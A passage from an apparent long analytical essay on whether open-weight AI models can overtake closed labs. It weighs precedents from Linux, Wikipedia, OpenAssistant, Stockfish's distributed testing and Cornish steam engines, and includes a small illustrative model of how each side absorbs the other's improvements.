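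Sernau argued that LoRA updates can be merged because they are "stackable". Two updates are easy to add together, since they are grids of numbers. But if two people start from the same model and one trains an update for mathematics while the other trains one for dialogue, each changes the same weights without allowing for the other's changes, so the combined model may be worse at both tasks. The second person can avoid this by starting from the first one's finished model, but then people have to work one after another, which gives up much of the benefit of having a crowd. Sernau also saw that a new base model makes old updates useless, and suggested distilling the old model's abilities into the new one.

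LeCun has a more ambitious plan for merging. In Project Tapestry, which he helped launch through the AI Alliance, partners would train one global model on their own private data and exchange only parameter vectors (lists of weights), so every contribution would go into the shared model from the start. The partners would still have to supply a lot of computing power.

Contributors also need the means to improve a model, and here the comparison with ordinary software is weakest. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, observes that open-source software relies on donated labour, which requires little from volunteers beyond their time. Training a model also takes expensive hardware and electricity, and he asks who will pay for it. Artzi is a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, but he is sympathetic to open models, which academic researchers like him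 depend on. Advocates seem to accept the point in practice. The signatories of the Nvidia letter ask policymakers to give startups and researchers more computing power, and Hugging Face sought $100 million worth from OpenAI after OpenAI's agents attacked the company.

Zemlin's best counterexample is a Stanford project that trained an open model to reason at length. The training used 1,000 worked examples, took 26 minutes and cost $30, and the resulting model nearly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics problems. Zemlin notes that the starting model had cost far more. The researchers could afford the last step because someone else had paid for the earlier ones.

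### Who gains from a shared discovery

Even if outsiders produce a steady stream of real improvements, closed labs can use them too. In Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), LeCun explains that open research speeds up progress because everyone picks up every good idea, and that the leaders will be whoever builds on shared ideas fastest. This supports the claim that publication helps the whole field, but it weakens the case that open models will win. BGR quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicting that American and Chinese labs would soon apply DeepSeek's efficiency gains to training runs costing billions of dollars.

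A small calculation makes the condition for gaining ground exact. It is an original illustration with invented numbers, and none of these authors proposed it. Say that each improvement is worth one point and that no two are the same. Open developers find i_o improvements a month and closed labs find i_c. Closed labs absorb a share s_o of the open improvements, and open developers absorb a share s_c of the closed ones. Each side's monthly progress is then:

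open = i_o + s_c × i_c

closed = i_c + s_o × i_o

Subtracting one from the other shows that open models gain ground only if

i_o(1 − s_o) > i_c(1 − s_c)

So the only improvements that affect the gap are those the other side fails to absorb.

| Case | i_o | i_c | s_o | s_c | Open progress | Closed progress | Open minus closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed labs absorb most open work | 3 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.7 | −0.7 |
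| Open developers absorb more than closed labs do | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 3.5 | +1.1 |
| As the first row, with three times as much open invention | 9 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 10.1 | −0.1 |

In the first row, the open side invents 50% more than the closed side but still falls behind by 0.7 points a month. The closed labs would progress by 2 points a month alone, but they progress by 4.7 because other people publish. The second row has the same rates of invention as the first, but open models gain 1.1 points a month. In the last row, tripling open invention barely makes up for the closed labs' ability to absorb nearly everything. At those shares, open developers would have to invent more than five times as much as closed labs to gain any ground.

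Nobody has measured s_o or s_c, but there are reasons to expect s_o to be higher. Closed labs can read open papers and code and examine open weights, while open developers mostly see a closed model's answers. Open developers can distil from those answers and hire the people who built the model, which was how Sernau expected secrets to escape. But they can't see the closed lab's training methods or what it learns from its customers. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models a similar trade-off, in which an established developer's disclosures make a newcomer's work cheaper, by an amount that depends on how compatible their systems are, while the established developer also learns privately from use. Under one set of prices, the established developer keeps its customer only if the private learning is worth at least as much as what the newcomer gets from the disclosures.

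If closed labs also get more out of an idea because they have more computing power, s_o could exceed 1, in which case every open discovery would widen their lead.

Advocates of openness have three good replies, one of which is that closed labs are slow to adopt outside ideas. Sernau complained that Google underused LoRA even though it bore directly on some of the company's most ambitious projects. If a lab never adopts an idea, s_o falls, but late adoption has a smaller effect than it seems to. Suppose closed labs absorb every open improvement after D_o months and open developers absorb every closed one after D_c months. The open side's lead then settles at a constant, i_o × D_o − i_c × D_c. If open developers make 3 improvements a month and closed labs make 2, and the delays are D_o = 2 and D_c = 4, open models stay 2 points behind. Slow adoption can therefore explain a steady gap in either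 direction, but not a growing one. Large companies aren't always slow, either. LeCun recalls that nearly every speech recogniser on mobile phones used neural networks within eighteen months of the first papers showing that they helped.

Another reply is that independent groups explore more varied directions. Sernau described outside researchers as searching "breadth-first", trying many approaches at once where Google pursued a few, and Artzi also expects open development to encourage more creative rethinking. This variety should raise i_o, but it affects which side improves faster only if some of the results are hard for closed labs to use, perhaps because they rely on a different network design or serve a specialist group the labs don't care about. Closed labs will copy an unusual idea that works well on a general-purpose model.

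Delangue's complaint about duplicated secret work bears on i_c. If three closed labs each spend a fortune finding the same trick, the frontier advances only once, so closed labs invent less than their budgets suggest. This may be the best of the replies, because it holds even if everyone reads every published paper. Hazy Research (2023), a Stanford group that answered Sernau's memo the day after it leaked, made a related point about TensorFlow, Google's software for building neural networks. Google tested TensorFlow on its own chips with its own models, so Google had to be excellent at everything by itself. The rival PyTorch drew on Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and many others, and it won. But TensorFlow was open source too, so the two projects differed in how well they worked with outsiders, and closed labs were as free as anyone to use PyTorch. The Stanford group was also proud that everyone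 was using FlashAttention, a faster way of running part of a language model that came from its circle. It thought that the technical moats were eroding but that the "business and resources moat" would last.

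## Open-source software as a precedent

Advocates of open models most want to repeat the success of Linux, an operating system, which is the software that manages a computer's hardware and lets other programs use it. Linus Torvalds began writing Linux in 1991 as a student in Finland. It now runs most web servers and, through Android, most phones, and it displaced products from some of the largest computer companies. What this implies for AI depends on why Linux succeeded.

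### What advocates infer from Linux

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the best-known comparison between open models and Linux in a letter that accompanied the Llama 3.1 models in July 2024. Before Linux, the big computer companies each sold their own closed version of the Unix operating system. Linux eventually outperformed and replaced many of them, and Zuckerberg inferred that open models would overtake closed ones in the same way. He expected Llama models to be the most advanced in the industry from the following year, but they weren't. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* described Llama in 2026 as fading, and Meta has since turned to closed models. That counts against his forecast for Meta, but the comparison could still hold for other open developers.

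LeCun drew a similar parallel in his United Nations speech of June 2026. According to the UN's automatic transcript, he said that anyone starting an internet service in the late 1990s had to buy proprietary machines from Sun Microsystems, Dell or Hewlett-Packard and run proprietary software on them. He said that ordinary hardware running open-source software "completely wiped out" these products in the early 2000s, and he called the same outcome for AI inevitable because customers want open platforms, which he described as cheaper, more secure and easier to run locally. This is an argument about what people will buy, and it could be right even if closed models stay ahead.

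David Siegel, who co-founded the investment firm Two Sigma, had an office next to Richard Stallman's at MIT in the 1980s. Stallman founded the free software movement, which holds that everyone should be able to read, change and share the programs they use. In *I argued with the father of open source for 2 years*, Siegel (2026) recalls insisting that software would advance only if companies kept control of their code. He changed his mind after about two years because he came to see software as a body of knowledge that grows stronger when people share it. His main example is GCC, a program Stallman wrote to translate code into instructions a computer can execute. Thousands of others then improved it.

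Siegel fears that AI is becoming closed while its methods are still unsettled, but he doesn't predict that open models will take the lead. He accepts that the largest companies may continue to dominate the building of ever larger models, and wants governments and charities to pay for a credible open alternative. He also objects that the companies celebrated for openness publish the code that runs a model but withhold the code and data used to build it.

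### How Linux development works

Programmers write Linux as source code, text that people can read, and a compiler such as GCC translates it into a form the computer can run. The core of Linux, the kernel, had over 43 million lines by July 2026, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026). Nearly 6.4 million of these belong to the software that operates AMD's graphics chips.

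To fix a bug, someone edits a few files, compiles the kernel and checks that the bug is gone. They then send a patch, a short text showing which lines to remove and add, to a public mailing list and to the maintainer responsible for that part of the kernel. Others can criticise the patch or test it on their own machines. If the maintainer accepts it, they add their name to the record and pass it on, usually in a batch, until it reaches Torvalds.

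Torvalds accepts new features for about two weeks, a period called the merge window. He then publishes a series of release candidates, trial versions that should receive only fixes. Linux Journal's *Linux Kernel 7.2 Officially Released* (2026) reports that version 7.2 took seven release candidates and about two months.

Even in Linux, merging changes takes a lot of skilled work. *Development statistics for 6.19* (Corbet, 2026) counts 14,344 changes from 2,141 developers in a 70-day release cycle, or about 200 a day. Of the patches, 56% had a named reviewer and 10% a named tester. Charles Keepax alone approved 310 changes, more than four a day.

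Few of these people are volunteers. In Corbet's count, developers known to be working without an employer wrote 3.9% of the changes, and people whose employer he couldn't identify wrote another 9.8%. Company employees wrote the remaining 86%, apart from a small share by consultants. Intel's staff wrote the most, at 11.1%. Ten years earlier, ten companies made nearly 57% of the changes and unpaid volunteers made 7.7%, according to the Linux Foundation's *The Top 10 Developers and Companies Contributing to the Linux Kernel*. The volunteers' share has therefore roughly halved.

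Many newcomers also leave quickly. Of the 5,424 people who first contributed between early 2019 and mid-2022, 36% took part in only one release, and just under 20% were still contributing in 2025. Linux therefore depends on both a large crowd and a much smaller, mostly salaried group of long-term contributors.

Companies can rely on one another's contributions to Linux partly because of its licence, the GNU General Public License. Under this "copyleft" licence, anyone may change the program, but those who distribute a changed version must offer its source code to the recipients on the same terms. A phone maker that changes Linux must share its changes with its customers, and its competitors can then use them. The developers of the chess engine Stockfish sued over a breach of a later version of this licence. Thousands of contributors also hold the copyright in their own parts of Linux, so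 no company can buy it and make it proprietary.

Copyleft applies only to people who distribute copies, so a company can change Linux for use on its own servers, sell a service that runs on them and keep the changes secret. This gap matters for AI because closed labs also sell access to their models without handing over copies. Permissive licences, such as the MIT licence on DeepSeek's R1, don't require anyone to share changes, even when they distribute copies. Nobel and colleagues give the example of Apple, which used open-source code, including the Berkeley version of Unix, to build the foundation of macOS and iOS but kept both products closed.

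### Why thousands of people can help

The classic account of Linux's success is *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), an essay by Eric Raymond, a programmer who had contributed to Stallman's project in the 1980s. Raymond contrasted two ways of writing software. In the cathedral style, a small group works in isolation and releases a program only when it seems finished. In the bazaar style, the leader constantly releases unfinished versions and takes contributions from anyone. Raymond had assumed that anything as complex as an operating system needed the cathedral style. Linux surprised him, so he tested the bazaar style on a project of his own, the email program fetchmail, and the project did well.

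His explanation is mostly about debugging, or finding and fixing faults. In the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, he wrote that Torvalds sometimes published more than one kernel a day around 1991, which kept users interested and got them to report problems. Raymond called the principle "Linus's Law": "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." A fault that one programmer can't solve will look simple to somebody in a large enough crowd, because each user runs the program differently and knows different things. The crowd is also better than a random sample, since people contribute only if they care about the program and can produce a plausible fix. Torvalds corrected Raymond by saying that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands it, and that finding it is the bigger challenge.

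Raymond had to explain how Linux escaped Brooks's law, the rule that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. Fred Brooks, who managed large software projects at IBM, reasoned that people working together have to coordinate, and that a group of N people contains this many pairs:

pairs = N(N − 1) / 2

The number of pairs in a group grows roughly with the square of its size, so ten people make 45 pairs and the 2,141 developers of Linux 6.19 make about 2.3 million. In *Beyond Brooks's Law*, Raymond says that the work done rises with the number of developers, N, while complexity and exposure to bugs rise with N², which implies that Linux should have been an unstable mess. He answers that people looking for faults need to coordinate only with whoever collects the fixes, not with one another. If each of N contributors deals with one maintainer, they have N connections to keep up instead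 of roughly N²/2.

This works only if the program is modular, made of parts that interact through a limited set of agreed rules. An engineer at AMD can rewrite much of the graphics driver without knowing how Linux stores files, as long as the driver still responds to the rest of the kernel in the agreed way. When a change affects several parts at once, their maintainers have to talk to each other, and Brooks's problem returns.

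People also have to look for the flaws in public code. In 2014, engineers discovered Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the open-source program that encrypts traffic for much of the internet. To confirm that a connection still worked, one computer could send another a short message to be sent back, along with the message's length. OpenSSL didn't check that length, so an attacker could send a tiny message, claim that it was 64 kilobytes long and receive other contents of the server's memory, which might include passwords. The faulty code had been public for about two years. Haese and Peukert, who study how companies affect open-source projects, think the episode showed how few resources such critical software had. It also fits Torvalds's correction rather well, since the repair took only a few lines of code once somebody had found the problem.

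AI tools can now do some of the code review. TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* (2026) reports that Torvalds attributed many of the fixes in an unusually large August release candidate to review by AI tools. Such tools need access to source code, but a closed company can also use them on its own code.

### How long Linux took, and where it didn't win

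The best evidence on how quickly Linux displaced Unix comes from IDC, a market research firm that tracked server spending by operating system. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows Servers Catching Up with Unix* (2006) gives IDC's 2005 figures for Windows and Unix, and LinuxInsider gives the one for Linux. The later figures come from InternetNews' *Linux Server Revenues Growing Faster Than Windows, Hit $2.4 Billion in 1Q12* and Kerner's *Linux Server Revenues Rise as UNIX Falls in 3Q13* (2013). The 2012 amounts for Windows and Unix are calculated from their market shares.

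| Period | Windows | Unix | Linux | Linux revenue per dollar of Unix revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005, full year | $17.7 billion | $17.5 billion | $5.7 billion | $0.33 |
| 2012, first quarter | about $5.8 billion | about $2.1 billion | $2.4 billion | $1.13 |
| 2013, third quarter | $6.1 billion | $1.3 billion | $3.4 billion | $2.62 |

Unix servers therefore still brought in three times as much revenue as Linux servers in 2005, and Linux passed Unix between then and 2012, 14 to 21 years after Torvalds began. LeCun's "early 2000s" is too early for the market as a whole, though it may be right for new internet companies, which were his subject. Revenue also understates Linux's use because Unix machines cost more. But two of the companies he named, Hewlett-Packard and Dell, adapted. According to Network Computing, they were among the three largest sellers of Linux servers in the mid-2000s,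 with 26.9% and 17.4% of the market.

Linux rose faster among supercomputers. It first appeared on the list of the world's 500 fastest in 1998 and was the most common operating system on it by 2004, according to Slashdot's *All 500 of the World's Top 500 Supercomputers Are Running Linux* (2017). The last two machines running Unix dropped off the list in November 2017.

CRN's *Windows Servers Gain Traction Over Unix* quotes an IDC analyst from about 2005 who didn't believe Linux could overtake Unix or Windows. Linux overtook Unix within a few years, which is a good reason not to be too sure that open models will stay behind. Her forecast about Windows held up better, at least for a while. Windows servers still earned 1.8 times as much revenue as Linux servers in late 2013. An analyst quoted by LinuxInsider noted that Linux's supporters had expected it to take customers from Microsoft, but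 that it had mostly taken them from Unix.

Linux never came close to the same success on desktop computers. It's FOSS's *Linux Runs on All of the Top 500 Supercomputers, Again!* celebrates Linux's success but notes that it struggles for desktop market share. Most people use whatever system came with their computer, need it to run the programs they already have, and are rarely able to repair it themselves. Linux did best among customers who employed engineers. If AI follows the same pattern, open models should do better with companies that host their own software than with people who use a chatbot app.

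Linux beat Unix only partly because it had many contributors. TechCentral.ie's *Linux dominates supercomputing* (2017) first points to the fragmentation of Unix, which came in many incompatible versions, each tied to one vendor's processors. Linux was free and ran on cheap standard hardware, so a buyer could change suppliers easily. LeCun's comparison is strongest on this point, because a company that uses an open-weight model can also move it from one host to another.

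Linux also had a target that changed slowly. Unix was about twenty years old when Torvalds started, and books and standards described how such a system should behave. Raymond, who admired Torvalds, wrote that Linux "didn't represent any awesome conceptual leap forward". He thought Torvalds's gift was for engineering and for finding the easiest way to a known result. So Linux is evidence that an open project can match an established design and refine it for decades, but weaker evidence that one can overtake rivals who release something substantially better every few months.

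### Source code and weights

A programmer who suspects a bug in Linux can read the code, trace a particular value through it and find the faulty line. Kimi K3 has about 65,000 weights for every line of the Linux kernel, and a single weight rarely means anything by itself. Outsiders can still find some of a model's faults by testing it. Nobel and colleagues think crowds help somewhat with this, as they do in software, but only with tests that don't require understanding how the developer made the model. If finding a fault is the harder part, as Torvalds said, this help still counts in favour of open models.

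With model weights, though, flaws are often easier to find than to fix. A user might notice in an afternoon that a model invents legal cases, but correcting this without damaging anything else might take a long series of training experiments. Nobel and colleagues observe that a business that finds a deep flaw in an open-weight model may have to ask the original developer to fix it, as it would with a proprietary one. Customers of closed models find faults too, and the owner of a closed model has the data and training code needed to fix them.

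A decent home computer can compile the whole Linux kernel in under an hour, and after a small edit it has to recompile only the affected files, so contributors can test many changes that turn out to be wrong. The equivalent test for a model is another pretraining run, which at the frontier costs more than almost any outsider could pay. Fine-tuning is much cheaper, but its results are harder to judge. A patch meant to stop a crash usually either stops it or doesn't, whereas a change in training may raise one score by a point and lower another, and it takes many tests to tell a real gain from luck.

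Patches also accumulate in a way that changes to weights don't. When two people edit different parts of the kernel, both edits go in. If they edit the same lines, the merge stops and someone has to choose between them. Merging two fine-tuned copies of a model produces no such warning when one degrades the other. Useful code can also survive for decades. Linux kept a driver ported from another system in 1998 until version 7.2 in 2026, when it was dropped because nobody was using it any more. But fine-tuning has to be repeated for each new version of a model.

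Having the source code also protects a community when a sponsor loses interest. In 2021 the company behind Elasticsearch, a search engine, put it under more restrictive terms. Haese and Peukert describe how the community split and others used the source code to build alternative versions. Siegel's complaint that an openness its owner can switch off "is not a foundation; it is a favor" seems right about Llama. When Meta turned to closed models, outsiders kept every Llama model they had downloaded, but they had neither the data nor the full training code to make the next one.

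Training a model also takes computing power that volunteers can't easily donate, as Artzi objected, although they might be able to pool hardware. But Linux is no longer a volunteer project, and its history is a better precedent for advocates than the bazaar. Intel pays engineers to improve Linux because it sells more chips when Linux runs well on them. A chipmaker or hosting company could pay for a shared open model for the same reason, and Nvidia already releases models of its own. The bill would be much larger, though, and a company that spends heavily on a model may be more tempted to keep it proprietary than one that has paid for a driver.

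### The parts of AI that work like Linux

Defenders of the comparison can reply that weights are only one part of AI. Training code, the inference software that runs finished models, and data preparation tools are ordinary source code, and people patch it, test it and merge changes to it much as they do with Linux. PyTorch is an obvious example. A programmer who makes inference software faster can measure the gain on one machine, and everyone who uses the software benefits, whichever model they run.

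Haese and Peukert found evidence that this kind of collaboration works in a study of 13,740 open-source AI projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. After a new company joined a project, outside contributions rose and stayed higher over the following year, whether a community or a company ran the project. The owners also contributed more. Companies may prefer to join projects that are about to grow anyway, so joining may not have caused all of the increase. Still, the result suggests that companies don't generally drive volunteers away. The researchers saw a similar pattern when Microsoft rebuilt its Edge browser on Chromium, Google's open-source browser code. Chromium gained new contributors, and more security flaws were reported and fixed. Nobel and colleagues are more critical of Chromium, saying it has given Google outsized control over how the web develops.

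Datasets fall somewhere in between. They consist of text that people can read, so a contributor can propose deleting spam or adding a collection of physics problems, and a maintainer can decide by reading the material. Merging is easy, and thousands of people can work on different parts without interfering with one another. But a document that looks good may not improve the model, and the only sure way to find out is to train with and without it. Testing on small models takes little compute and gives a rough answer, but that answer may not hold for large models.

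So the defenders are right about a large part of AI development. But closed labs can use the same tools, so better tools alone do not help open models catch up.

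## Wikipedia, chess engines and steam engines as precedents

Advocates' other favourite precedent is Wikipedia. Unlike Linux, which depends on skilled and mostly salaried programmers, it is written by volunteers who need no qualifications. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler coined the term "peer production" for projects of this kind, which *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage* (2023) describes as many people making small contributions that add up to something larger.

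LeCun made his version of the comparison in a TIME interview dated 26 January 2024, when he was still at Meta. Asked whether Meta should go on releasing weights as its models approached human ability, he replied that people would soon get nearly all their information through AI assistants and shouldn't depend on a closed system for it. He didn't think a commercial company on the American West Coast could produce Wikipedia: "Wikipedia is crowdsourced because it works." He said AI systems would likewise need people in every country to help train or at least fine-tune them, and he didn't expect anyone to do that for a company's closed model.

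LeCun was talking about breadth, and he has a good case there. Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System*, report that Wikipedia has over 65 million articles in more than 340 languages. Google launched a rival called Knol in 2008, offered its authors a share of the advertising money, and closed it in 2012. But a model could know more languages and cultures than its competitors and still be worse at mathematics. LeCun did say in the same interview that opening AI up makes progress as fast as possible, but by then he was answering a question about misuse and no longer discussing Wikipedia.

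### Why Wikipedia beat Nupedia

Wikipedia's founders tried expert review first. In 2000 Jimmy Wales hired Larry Sanger, a philosopher, to run a free encyclopedia called Nupedia. Anyone could write for it, but each article had to pass through seven steps under an advisory board whose members mostly had doctorates. Sanger recalls in *The Early History of Nupedia and Wikipedia* that the first approved article, on atonality in music, came out in the summer of 2000. By the winter of 2001 Nupedia had approved about 25 articles.

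Wikipedia began on 15 January 2001 as a way to collect raw material for Nupedia, though most of Nupedia's board wanted nothing to do with it. Wikipedia had about 600 articles by the end of that month and 3,900 in May. Sanger counts 13,000 by early October in *The Early History of Nupedia and Wikipedia, Part II*.

Wikipedia let people contribute as little as a comma, whereas Nupedia's smallest contribution was a whole article. Edits to Wikipedia appeared at once, and Sanger encouraged people to post unfinished drafts because somebody else might finish them. The software kept every earlier version of a page, so undoing a bad edit took seconds, which made it fairly safe to let strangers edit. Readers could also judge an article without knowing how it was produced. For example, someone who knew when a battle took place could see that the article had the wrong year.

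Openness alone doesn't explain Wikipedia's success. Benjamin Mako Hill, a researcher at MIT, compared Wikipedia with seven earlier collaborative online encyclopedias, and Nieman Lab's *The contribution conundrum* (2011) summarises his findings. Wikipedia used the familiar form of an encyclopedia article, while some of its rivals were trying to invent a new kind of reference work. It was the only one of the eight that didn't build its own software, which left its founders free to recruit writers. Its articles were also unsigned, so people felt free to change them.

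Sanger also disputes that experts caused Nupedia's failure. He blames a lack of money and of his own time, and says the board had eventually accepted a simple two-step review that would soon have produced thousands of articles, though this was never tested. Nupedia did give Wikipedia a good start, since its mailing list had about 2,000 people, several of whom became Wikipedia's first experienced editors.

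### Accuracy, and the shrinking crowd

The journal Nature published the best-known test of Wikipedia's quality in December 2005. Its news staff sent 50 experts pairs of science entries, one from Wikipedia and one from the Encyclopædia Britannica website, without revealing which was which. In the 42 usable reviews, the experts found eight serious errors, four in each encyclopedia. They also found 162 smaller errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica. *Nature study measures Wikipedia against Britannica* (2005), an article in Wikipedia's community newspaper The Signpost, gives the averages for these smaller problems as 3.9 per Wikipedia article and 2.9 per Britannica article.

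Encyclopædia Britannica demanded a retraction. Its *Fatally Flawed* (2006) pointed out that a third more errors is hardly "close", and that Nature had never checked whether its reviewers were right. Some of the text under review came from a yearbook or a children's edition. One reviewer saw only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids, and another got passages from two articles joined together. Nature (2006) refused to retract, replying that it had used excerpts from both encyclopedias and that reviewers who didn't know the source would have been as unfair to one as to the other.

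Nature's reply is convincing about bias but much less so about the stitched-together article. Nature also noted that Britannica disputed fewer than half of the reviewers' points. If Britannica was right about all of those, and the reviewers made no mistakes about Wikipedia, Britannica would still have had about 1.5 errors per article. So volunteers had come close to the accuracy of a professional encyclopedia in under five years, at least in science, but had not passed it. Like the developers of Linux, they were trying to match something that changed slowly.

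The number of editors then began to fall. *MoodBar* (2014) defines an active editor as a registered user who makes at least five edits in a month. On English Wikipedia, the number of active editors peaked at about 56,400 in March 2007. By mid-2025 the number of people editing articles each month had fallen by 69% and the number of edits by 55%, according to Reeves and colleagues. The most active 1% of editors now do a larger share of the work on articles than before. The Signpost (2020) shows a similar rise and decline in the other large language editions, even though readership kept growing.

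Wikipedia's defences against bad edits seem to have caused part of this. Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2013), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, argue that editors coped with the influx of newcomers by tightening quality control and using automated tools to reject contributions, which drove away people who meant well. About 40% of editors who reached ten edits in 2004 were still editing a year later, compared with about 10% of those who reached ten edits in 2009.

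*Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) reviews experiments in retaining newcomers, few of which have helped much. A symbolic award on German Wikipedia raised the share of newcomers active in the following month from 35% to 42%. A new homepage with suggested tasks, tried on 244,060 newcomers in 27 languages, got slightly more people to make a first edit but did not keep them editing.

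Language models have added a new strain, because a fluent paragraph now takes seconds to write but still takes as long as ever to check. English Wikipedia's editors argued about this for years and blocked AI-written text in March 2026. An open project can evidently receive more contributions than its experienced members can review.

### What an edit to a model would be

Nobody can correct a model by editing its weights by hand, so the closest equivalent to a Wikipedia edit is a training example, such as a question with a good answer. Ordinary people can write training examples, and other people can judge them.

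The German non-profit LAION started OpenAssistant, a project based on this idea, in late 2022. On its website, some volunteers wrote questions and others wrote the answers a good assistant would give. Others ranked competing answers and flagged bad ones. When LAION published the collection in April 2023, more than 13,500 volunteers had written about 161,000 messages in 35 languages and given 461,000 ratings. LAION and others used the data to fine-tune open models.

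The project therefore had small contributions, easy editing and readable text, which are much of what made Wikipedia work. But unlike a Wikipedia edit, a volunteer's answer had no effect until somebody paid for a training run, and removing a harmful example afterwards meant training again. Volunteers could see that an answer was good but not whether adding it would make the model better. LeCun's hope of worldwide participation was only partly met, since around seven in ten messages were in English or Spanish. LAION stopped collecting contributions in October 2023.

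The collection was also tiny compared with a large model's training data. If each message averaged 150 tokens, the volunteers wrote about 24 million tokens, whereas LeCun told TIME that a large model typically trains on 10 trillion. That is roughly 400,000 times as many. Wikipedia's volunteers write the whole encyclopedia, but OpenAssistant's could only help fine-tune models that other people had pretrained.

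### Stockfish and its testing network

Chess engines, the programs that choose chess moves, are a closer precedent than Linux or Wikipedia because people can measure an engine's strength. The best-known engine, Stockfish, is free and open source.

Improving an engine looks simple, but it is hard to tell whether a change has helped. The blog post *Chess Engines* (2015) explains that programmers can check that an engine's moves are legal but can't check its strategy, because they don't know the right move either. They have to play a very large number of games. Marco Costalba, one of Stockfish's developers, announced the solution in May 2013 in a forum post, *Fishtest Distributed Testing Framework*. Gary Linscott had written a system that spread the games across volunteers' computers. It works like this:

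1. A contributor edits Stockfish's source code and submits the change.
2. The Fishtest server sets up a match between the current version and the changed one.
3. Volunteers' computers download the source code of both versions, a book of chess openings and a program that manages the games. As Stockfish's *Welcome to Fishtest* explains, each computer then compiles the two engines and plays them against each other in the background.
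4. Each computer reports back after every eight games, according to Stockfish's *Fishtest faq*, so a volunteer who switches off loses about two minutes of work.
5. The server keeps updating a statistical test until the evidence is clear either way.
6. If the change passes in fast games, it has to pass again in slower ones. The maintainers can then merge it.

Step 5 makes the scheme affordable. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and an engine that is d points stronger than its opponent can expect to score

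1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

per game, counting a draw as half a point. A typical successful change might be worth 2 points, which means scoring 50.3% instead of 50%. If 60% of games end in draws, it takes about 48,000 games for a gain that small to stand out from luck. At Fishtest's fast speed, that would keep one processor core busy for about 17 days. A thousand cores would finish in under half an hour.

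Fishtest usually doesn't need that many games, because it doesn't fix the number in advance. It uses a sequential probability ratio test, which compares two hypotheses: that the change is worth some target gain, and that it is worth nothing. After each batch, the server calculates

LLR = ln(probability of these results if the gain is real / probability if it is zero)

With a 5% risk of error on each side, the server accepts the change when the LLR rises above 2.94 and rejects it when the LLR falls below −2.94. A bad change usually fails early, so the network can start testing the next one. The engines also play each opening twice, swapping colours, and Fishtest scores the two games as a pair with five possible outcomes. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, this substantially reduces the number of games needed.

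Most volunteers therefore give computer time, and far fewer write code. A contributor to the forum thread *Beta for Stockfish distributed testing* hoped that the public list of whose computers had played the most games would encourage friendly competition. In the 2025 release notes for version 17.1, the Stockfish team called reliable testing resources "key for the progress of the engine".

### Neural networks, commercial rivals and the ChessBase case

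Stockfish's main rivals in the 2010s were commercial engines, chiefly Komodo and Houdini. In the Top Chess Engine Championship, the leading public contest, Stockfish won the final in 2014, lost the next two to Komodo, and won again in 2016. Houdini won in 2017. Stockfish or another open engine, Leela Chess Zero, won every main season from 2018 to 2024.

Leela was based on a closed lab's published research. In December 2017 DeepMind described AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself and then beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. DeepMind published the method but not the program. Linscott, who had built Fishtest, helped start Leela as an open version in early 2018. A server sent the latest neural network to volunteers, whose graphics cards played it against itself and returned the games. A central machine trained a better network on those games and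 sent it out again. In May 2019 Leela beat Stockfish by 53.5 to 46.5 in the championship final.

Volunteers reproduced a leading lab's result in about seventeen months, working only from a paper. This is probably the best evidence among these precedents for what outsiders can do with a published method. But DeepMind had used thousands of its own chips for a single project and then moved on to other problems, so Leela's volunteers were trying to match a system that was no longer being improved. The commercial engines came from small teams in a small market. Open chess engines have not had to keep up with companies that spend billions of dollars a year to stay ahead.

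Stockfish adopted neural networks too. Yu Nasu had designed a small network for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, that ran quickly on ordinary processors. Hisayori Noda adapted it for Stockfish, and the maintainers merged it in August 2020. The change added roughly 90 Elo points, enough to score about 63% against the previous version. Later networks learned partly from Leela's games, so one open project helped improve the other.

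This complicates the argument that nobody can merge changes to weights because nobody can read them. A contributor to Stockfish can train a new network and upload it to be tested in games. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* describes the procedure, which is much like the one for a code change. The maintainers don't have to understand the weights if 50,000 games show that the network wins. Two people's networks still can't both be adopted, as two patches could, so each new network has to replace the last. The method is practical only because the networks are small enough for an enthusiast to train.

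Stockfish's licence also mattered. It is version 3 of the GNU General Public License, a later version of Linux's copyleft licence. The Chessprogramming wiki lists several phone and computer apps that comply with it by releasing their source code. In February 2021 the German company ChessBase began selling Fat Fritz 2, which was Stockfish with a different network and a few small changes. Stockfish's developers said that ChessBase had hidden this from its customers, and that Houdini 6, which it also sold, was another Stockfish derivative. They terminated ChessBase's licence and sued in July 2021. Under a settlement in November 2022, ChessBase stopped selling products containing Stockfish for a year and agreed to appoint someone to check its compliance with free-software licences.

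The licence protected Stockfish's code but not its ideas. Komodo's owners released a version with the same kind of neural network about three months after Stockfish did.

### Cornish steam engines

The last precedent comes from economic historians. None of the AI advocates discussed so far uses it, though it may suit their argument better than Linux does. *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) describes how the mine owners of Cornwall, in south-west England, improved the steam engines that pumped water from their copper and tin mines.

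Coal came to Cornwall by sea and was expensive, so engineers judged an engine by its duty, the pounds of water it could raise one foot on a bushel of coal. The best engine of 1772 had a duty of about 9.5 million. James Watt's improved design, patented in 1769, eventually reached 26 million. Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton charged a third of the cost of the fuel each engine saved, and used the broad patent to block other engineers' improvements, including a promising new engine by Jonathan Hornblower.

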